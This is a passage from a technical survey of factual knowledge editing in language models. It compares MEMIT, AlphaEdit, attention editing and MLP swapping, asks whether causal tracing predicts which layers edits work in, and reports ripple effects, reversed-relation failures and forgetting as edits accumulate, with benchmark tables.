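For each fact, MEMIT first finds a target vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the residual stream at the end of the subject's name, after the last edited layer. In GPT-J the edited layers are 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown that MLP layers play a strong role. Together, these six layers must produce the difference between the current vector and the target.

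The method then edits one layer at a time, starting with the lowest. Layer 3 should close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which should close the rest. If every edit meets its target, each layer contributes an equal share. MEMIT recalculates the activations after each edit, because a change in layer 3 also alters the keys and outputs of the layers above it.

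Within a layer, MEMIT replaces ROME's strict condition with a compromise. It minimises the squared error on the old facts plus the squared error on the new ones. Let N be the matrix whose columns are the new keys, and R the matrix whose columns are the changes needed in their outputs. The solution is

Δ = R Nᵀ (C₀ + N Nᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, to preserve old associations and memorise new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT includes memorisation in the error it minimises, which allows a single formula for a whole batch of edits.

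The two-neuron example shows the effect of this compromise. If C₀ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), MEMIT makes only 40 percent of ROME's change. The Space Needle's scores become 0.6 for Seattle and 0.4 for Paris, so the edit fails. If we divide C₀ by ten, MEMIT makes 87 percent of the change and the edit succeeds, but the market's Paris score rises from 0.08 to 0.17.

After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for generalisation and 73.7 for specificity. ROME, which made the same number of edits one after another, scored about 50 on all three, no better than chance. When MEMIT instead inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE, the model's top prediction was correct for 96.7 percent of the original questions and 89.7 percent of the paraphrases, up from about 26 percent of each before editing. Some relations were harder to change than others, and every method in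 the comparison had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays.

### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions that other facts use

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in a single batch, but keeping a model up to date would mean adding facts repeatedly, and small disturbances could accumulate. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent this by restricting the weight changes to directions that the facts being preserved do not use.

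Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of facts to preserve, in practice a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. A change Δ leaves the outputs for all these keys unaltered if ΔK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, whose eigenvalues show how much the preserved keys use each direction, and keeps only those with eigenvalues close to zero. If U is the matrix with these eigenvectors as its columns, the projection P = UUᵀ removes everything outside their directions. If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, then

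(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the preserved outputs stay exactly the same. In real models the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues kept directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01, so the protection is approximate.

In the two-neuron example, the sample keys span both directions, so the projection removes any edit. Suppose we add a third neuron that is inactive for all the preserved facts, and that the Space Needle's key is (1, 0, 0.5). The projection now keeps only the third number. A change of r × (0, 0, 2) moves the Space Needle fully to Paris, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. Pike Place Market, with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), keeps its original scores. But a landmark missing from the sample would also move towards Paris if it activated the third neuron.

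With V_N for the target outputs of the new keys N, and E for the keys of earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)N − V_N‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPE‖²

The first term rewards storing the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. The solution resembles MEMIT's:

ΔP = R NᵀP (E EᵀP + N NᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The preserved facts no longer compete with the new ones inside the inverse, because the projection has already dealt with them.

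The table compares the original CounterFact results. The results for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are mainly of historical interest because these models date from 2019 to 2022.

| Method and model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000, one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 (83.5) |
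| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000, in one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX | 10,000, in one batch | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 (81.6) |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 (89.5) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 (89.5) |

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit performed clearly better than MEMIT, but its specificity still fell by more than 20 points, so the projection did not fully protect facts about similar subjects. After the same number of edits to GPT-J, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 98.6, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mainly in specificity (75.5 compared with 63.6).

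### Larger numbers of edits and newer models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, repeated these experiments with the original code and obtained almost the same three scores after 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
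| GPT-J | 99.8, 96.1, 75.7 | 48.3, 48.9, 51.4 | 97.8, 89.7, 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3, 93.4, 69.0 | 49.0, 49.7, 49.5 | 69.4, 60.8, 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5, 90.9, 66.5 | 48.2, 47.5, 46.7 | 47.5, 47.1, 44.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5, 94.6, 66.1 | 49.2, 49.1, 51.3 | 48.5, 48.7, 51.8 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to chance. One plausible reason is that the new facts had used up the directions left free by the preserved ones. But GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits, which is hard to explain if those directions were used up. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Even if it is real, the result is not clearly better than MEMIT's from 2022, which had similar efficacy and generalisation and a specificity of 73.7, although MEMIT had the easier task of inserting all 10,000 facts at once.

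Newer models gave mixed results after 2,000 edits. Qwen2.5-3B did well, scoring 99.8, 88.8 and 80.0, with specificity only four points lower than before editing. Gemma 2 2B reached an efficacy of only 45.3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step that this model applies to the MLP's output. The editing formula assumes that a change in the output passes unaltered into the residual stream, but the normalisation rescales it. Phi-3 also scored near 50, but it had done so before any editing, so its result is weak evidence of how well AlphaEdit works.

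### Editing attention as well

If attention layers also hold facts, an edit confined to MLP layers could leave part of the old answer in place. Based on their causal tracing of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, Liu and colleagues proposed IntAttn-Edit in October 2025. This method edits both kinds of layer, treating the output matrix of an attention layer as another associative memory. The key is the matrix's input, which is the combined output of the attention heads, and the value is the matrix's output. The method calculates the change with MEMIT's formula.

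It then multiplies the changes to attention by α and the changes to the MLP layers by 1 − α, where α is attention's share of the causal-tracing effect (0.3 for Qwen and 0.1 for Mistral). In Qwen, it edits attention layers 2 to 4 and MLP layers 4 to 8.

The improvement over MEMIT was often small. After 500 edits from zsRE, Qwen gave the new answer in 92.1 percent of cases, compared with 91.1 percent with MEMIT, and Mistral did so in 86.2 percent, compared with 83.6 percent. The largest gain on Mistral was for counterfactual statements, from 72.2 to 77.8 percent with 500 edits. AlphaEdit was slightly ahead in one Qwen test, but reached only 57.5 percent on Mistral with 500 zsRE edits.

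Moderate values of α gave the best balance of results in both models, which supports editing attention as well as MLP layers. This is weaker evidence that attention stores the facts, because changing more matrices gives an editing method more ways to produce the new answer, wherever the old one came from. Qwen also gained less than Mistral on the 500 zsRE edits, although the tracing had assigned attention three times as large a share in Qwen as in Mistral.

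### Replacing the whole MLP

Garcia and colleagues suggest a more radical approach, which they call MLP swapping. If an MLP works as a separate memory, then instead of editing the existing weights, we can replace it with a new MLP that contains the revised facts.

They tested this on a one-layer transformer that completes sentences such as "The author of 1984 is". They trained an MLP with 512 neurons to store 16,384 book-author pairs, then froze it and trained the rest of the transformer around it, with a small additional component to handle the wording of the sentences. To edit facts, they trained a new MLP on the complete revised list and swapped it in without training the transformer further.

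The new MLP had to reproduce each author's whole vector. When Garcia and colleagues trained an MLP only to rank the right author first, it got every fact right when tested alone, but the transformer containing it was right only about 90 percent of the time.

The edits gave 2, 5 or 10 percent of the books a new author. The table shows the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity on a scale from 0 to 1. These measures are stricter than CounterFact's because the right author must be the top prediction.

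| Method | 2% of facts edited | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Older methods fall to about 30 percent when a tenth of the facts change, according to the paper's introduction, but the detailed results range from 55 percent down to almost zero. With 10 percent of the facts edited, MEMIT kept 99.5 percent of the other facts but inserted only 0.4 percent of the new ones, while ROME inserted 83.4 percent of the new facts but kept only 0.1 percent of the others. Swapping raised perplexity on the rest of the text by only 2 percent.

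This small MLP is hard to edit by adding changes to its existing weights because it stores facts so densely. Each key has only 512 numbers, and more than 14,000 facts must stay the same. Those facts probably leave no direction unused, so AlphaEdit can't add new facts without some disturbance to the others. Training a new MLP, by contrast, can change how all the facts are stored to fit the new ones. Garcia and colleagues also had to adapt the older methods to this one-layer model, although they tuned the settings of each method.

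Swapping the MLP requires a complete list of what it should store and a transformer that uses it as a replaceable memory. Garcia and colleagues had both because they built the model for this purpose. Nobody has such a list for an MLP layer in a pretrained language model, and the layer also does other work that a replacement would have to reproduce.

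## What do edits break, and does a successful edit show where a fact was stored?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, and the edited model gave the new answer. This could mean that the old fact was stored in that layer. If so, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing shows the largest effect for that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

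### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which can agree even when the individual facts do not. Hase and colleagues separately traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured what share of the lost probability this recovered. Many facts had their largest effects outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

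They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 2 to 99 percent, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the default layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

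These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for paraphrased questions, for effects on similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL and for fine-tuning. And because ROME succeeds at almost every layer, its success at a given layer doesn't show where the fact was stored.

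Perhaps tracing would predict success at a different kind of edit. GPT-J completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain", and the usual task is to change this to a false answer such as "Sweden". Hase and colleagues tried four alternatives:

- make the model give the answer it had given when noise corrupted the name
- lower the probability of "Spain"
- raise the probability of "Spain"
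- make the model answer "Spain" even when noise corrupts the name

The last task resembles tracing most closely and produced the strongest relationship. But across all five tasks and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained by the choice of layer alone.

An editing method can lower the probability of "Spain" by adding a vector that promotes other words, which leaves the old association in place. So the task doesn't really test deletion, which may explain why location didn't matter, even though erasing a fact would seem to require finding it.

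Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the layers' tracing effects and their editing success in the diffusion model LLaDA. In Dream, another diffusion model, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. These figures compare layers rather than individual facts, so the LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. Even for a single fact, tracing may identify different layers depending on the phrasing. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three phrasings and got layers 16, 12 and 20.

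### Why can an edit work in the "wrong" layer?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit may override the old fact instead of replacing it. Because the residual stream is a sum, a new contribution can outweigh an old one. Suppose the original layers add 5 to the score of "Seattle", and an edited layer adds 12 to the score of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the original contribution to "Seattle" is still there. Any layer whose output still reaches the prediction could hold the new association. Hase and colleagues write that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so.

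A second possibility is that tracing shows where the model moves information about a fact rather than where it stores the fact. If so, we have no reason to expect editing to work best where tracing shows the largest effect.

Hochman and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on their finding that recall usually takes several steps. If every step is necessary, changing any of them can change the answer. An edit could, for example, alter how an early layer represents the Space Needle, so that later layers retrieve a different city.

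These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions:

- If an edit overrides the old fact, the unedited layers should still raise the score of "Seattle" about as much as before. If it changes an earlier step, they should largely stop doing so. Researchers could check this by splitting the final scores into contributions from each layer.
- If edits work by changing a necessary step, they should be harder to make in layers that the model can skip, or after the subject's processing is complete.
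- If the traced layers only transport the fact, then copying their weights from a model that has learned a new fact should not transfer that fact. Weight grafting can test this.

Some evidence already bears on the second prediction. Hase and colleagues' edits still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. In the two models that Hochman and colleagues studied, the necessary processing of the subject ended at about block 5 or 8 on average. The models differ, but an edit as late as layer 25 probably doesn't change a necessary step, so overriding seems the better explanation. Hase and colleagues left a direct test of their hypothesis to future work.

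### Facts that should change along with the edit

Someone who learns that Prince had another brother can infer that the two probably had the same mother. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models answer consistently with such inferences. They used 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts.

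The table shows average accuracy in GPT-2 XL. MEND trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. In the examples, the edit gives Prince a new sibling.

| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A second step after the edited fact | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
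| A first step before the edited fact | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, so ROME made more than 60 percent of the answers wrong. Specificity on CounterFact doesn't measure this damage because it tests the same relation for other subjects. The damage probably occurs because ROME's key represents only the subject's name and not the question.

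Edits carried over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, with at least 86.8 percent accuracy in every setting. They carried over less well to the logical consequences of the edited fact when the subject was popular. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on questions about these consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have many more related facts to update.

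Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This scored 29 points higher than ROME on average in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX. The models can therefore work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it is in the prompt. ROME makes the model state the fact but doesn't make it as available for further reasoning.

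*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that, in earlier tests with questions of two to four steps, accuracy generally fell as the number of steps increased. *ChainEdit* (2025), which presents a method for handling logical consequences directly, describes them as the most challenging kind of ripple effect because the model has to combine the edited fact with its existing chains of reasoning.

### Reversed relations and synonyms

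Niu and colleagues added two tests of ROME to their work on knowledge neurons. The first reverses the relation. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The second replaces the answer with a related word. After an edit that changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist.

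| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited statement itself | 96.4–99.8% | 100% |
| Reversed relation (two datasets) | 23.7%, 25.2% | 33.4%, 33.6% |
| Related word | 52.4% | 58.4% |

In the Canada example, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This isn't clearly wrong, since the edit wasn't about Italy. But the model also still described Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". When Niu and colleagues edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for the synonym "tooth pain".

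Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes associations between particular words. This seems a fair description of ROME, but it is weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact, because a model could store knowledge in a richer form and still be changed only superficially by ROME's edit. ROME's key comes from the word "Canada", so a prompt that begins with "Rome" and never mentions Canada is unlikely to make the edited layer produce the new output.

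Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms may not always help us change its behaviour, but Niu and colleagues think it will help once researchers look beyond the MLP layers.

### When the model has to write the whole answer

Even the success rate for the edited question depends heavily on the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B Chat's wrong answers to questions. Success rates were about 96 percent on standard editing tests, but the average was 38.5 percent under the conditions of an ordinary question-answering test. In that setting, the methods ranged from 1.2 percent for GRACE to 61.1 percent for fine-tuning, with ROME at 58.5 percent.

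One reason is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test gives the model "Wilhelm Conrad" before checking whether it predicts "Röntgen". *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model's own earlier predictions, even wrong ones, therefore can't affect later ones.

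Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each difference between the two kinds of test on 3,000 questions, using Llama 3 8B and making each edit separately. Each row below adds one change to the row above:

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, earlier answer tokens supplied | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
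| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Removing the supplied tokens lowered ROME's score by about 8 points, but letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered it by 23. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued, repeating Röntgen's name over and over or adding something false. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the target answer, "April 1st", then added that this day ends at noon on April 2nd. The new association is in the model, but a user would not get a usable answer, so whether such a response counts as a failed edit depends on the purpose.

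The format of the prompt matters too. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited facts phrased as questions, then asked the model to complete a statement. The model failed to give the new answer about 70 percent of the time. For example, it gave 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

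### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta and colleagues mainly studied what happens when edits accumulate. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact. Along the way, they tested new edits, earlier edits and the models' performance on four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

At first, nearly every new ROME edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at the other tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made it lose almost everything, including the ability to do those tasks. The edited layer's weights had moved gradually away from their original values until that edit, when they jumped.

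Gupta and colleagues call these last edits disabling edits. When they applied one to a fresh model, the model still collapsed. On average, disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted longer, collapsing after about 1,400 edits, and the edit that triggered the collapse was harmless when applied first.

Edits that disable a model may result partly from ROME's original code, which used keys inconsistently. Yang and colleagues therefore tested R-ROME, a corrected version that its developers presented as a remedy for such collapses. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, R-ROME still answered only 0.1 percent of the edited questions correctly in each of three models, and MEMIT at most 0.2 percent. Fine-tuning reached 40.5 percent on average, but it ruined most answers to unrelated questions.

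MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, though still below 30 percent. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, accuracy on the first batch fell sharply as later batches arrived, and the later edits worked less and less well.

Newer methods delay this damage, but there is less evidence that they prevent it. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, which are much easier than writing a complete answer, models edited with AlphaEdit usually still performed well after 2,000 edits but fell close to chance after 5,000. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which introduces another method for continual editing, uses the model's own generated answers as a core measure. It reports that existing methods often do well with teacher forcing but degrade substantially without it after large weight changes.

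### Editing one entity in a ring

Benchmarks measure which answers an edit changes, but not what happens to the representations behind them. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) examined these representations in a two-layer transformer trained on facts about 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the entities in three random circular orders. Each fact identifies the entity that is one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the circles.

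The trained model recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the circle. Its internal vectors also formed rings that matched the circular orders. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts and measured how far the entities had moved relative to one another:

distortion = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is a table of the distances between all pairs of entities.

The damage depended on how far the new answer was from the old one. If the edit replaced an entity with its neighbour in the circle, accuracy on relations the method was supposed to protect fell by about 2 percentage points. If the new answer was two steps away, accuracy fell by about 67 points and the distortion was roughly 12 times as large. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across edited models, distortion explained about 90 percent of the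 variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering, and found the same relationship with distance for the other methods they tested, including AlphaEdit.

They saw something similar in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

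The synthetic model is an extreme case, because its facts are all positions in three circles and a false fact contradicts many others. Most facts about athletes or cities are less closely connected. The correlation also doesn't prove that the distortion causes the errors, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, since a larger change to the weights could produce both.

### What shared storage predicts

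Much of this damage follows from storing many facts in the same weights. In ROME's formula, every other key receives some fraction of the change r, and keys similar to the edited one receive more. This fits the loss of other facts about Prince. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space. A more distant new answer probably requires a larger r, which could explain why damage in the rings increased with distance.

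Repeated edits should also cause gradual forgetting. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated fact's margin, its lead over the best wrong answer, by 2 percent of its original size, randomly up or down. After N edits, the typical total shift is 2√N percent, which is 20 percent after 100 edits and 100 percent after 2,500. At that point, many facts would have lost their lead. If every shift reduced the margin, 50 edits would erase it. A memory with narrower margins would fail sooner, so dense storage should make a model harder to edit repeatedly.

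This calculation does not predict a sudden collapse. A sudden collapse requires either an unusually large change to the weights or a point at which later layers can no longer use the edited layer's output. An unstable formula could cause such a large change even if the model kept every fact in a separate place.

Shared storage doesn't explain the failures with reversed relations either. It would make an edit affect too many facts, but here the edit affects too few. A model with one neuron per fact could fail in the same way if it used different neurons for "Canada's capital" and "the country whose capital is Rome".

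Edits probably fail on questions with several steps for yet another reason. To name the city where Watts Humphrey went to university, a model has to identify the university and then its city. Niu and colleagues cite a test in which an edit changed the university from Trinity College to Harvard, so the city should have changed from Dublin to Boston. Edits carried over to such questions only about half the time, compared with about 90 percent for simple rephrasings. ROME chooses its new vector to make the model output "Harvard", but this doesn't ensure that the layers linking universities to cities will respond to the vector as they would to Harvard, or that they come late enough in the model to use it.
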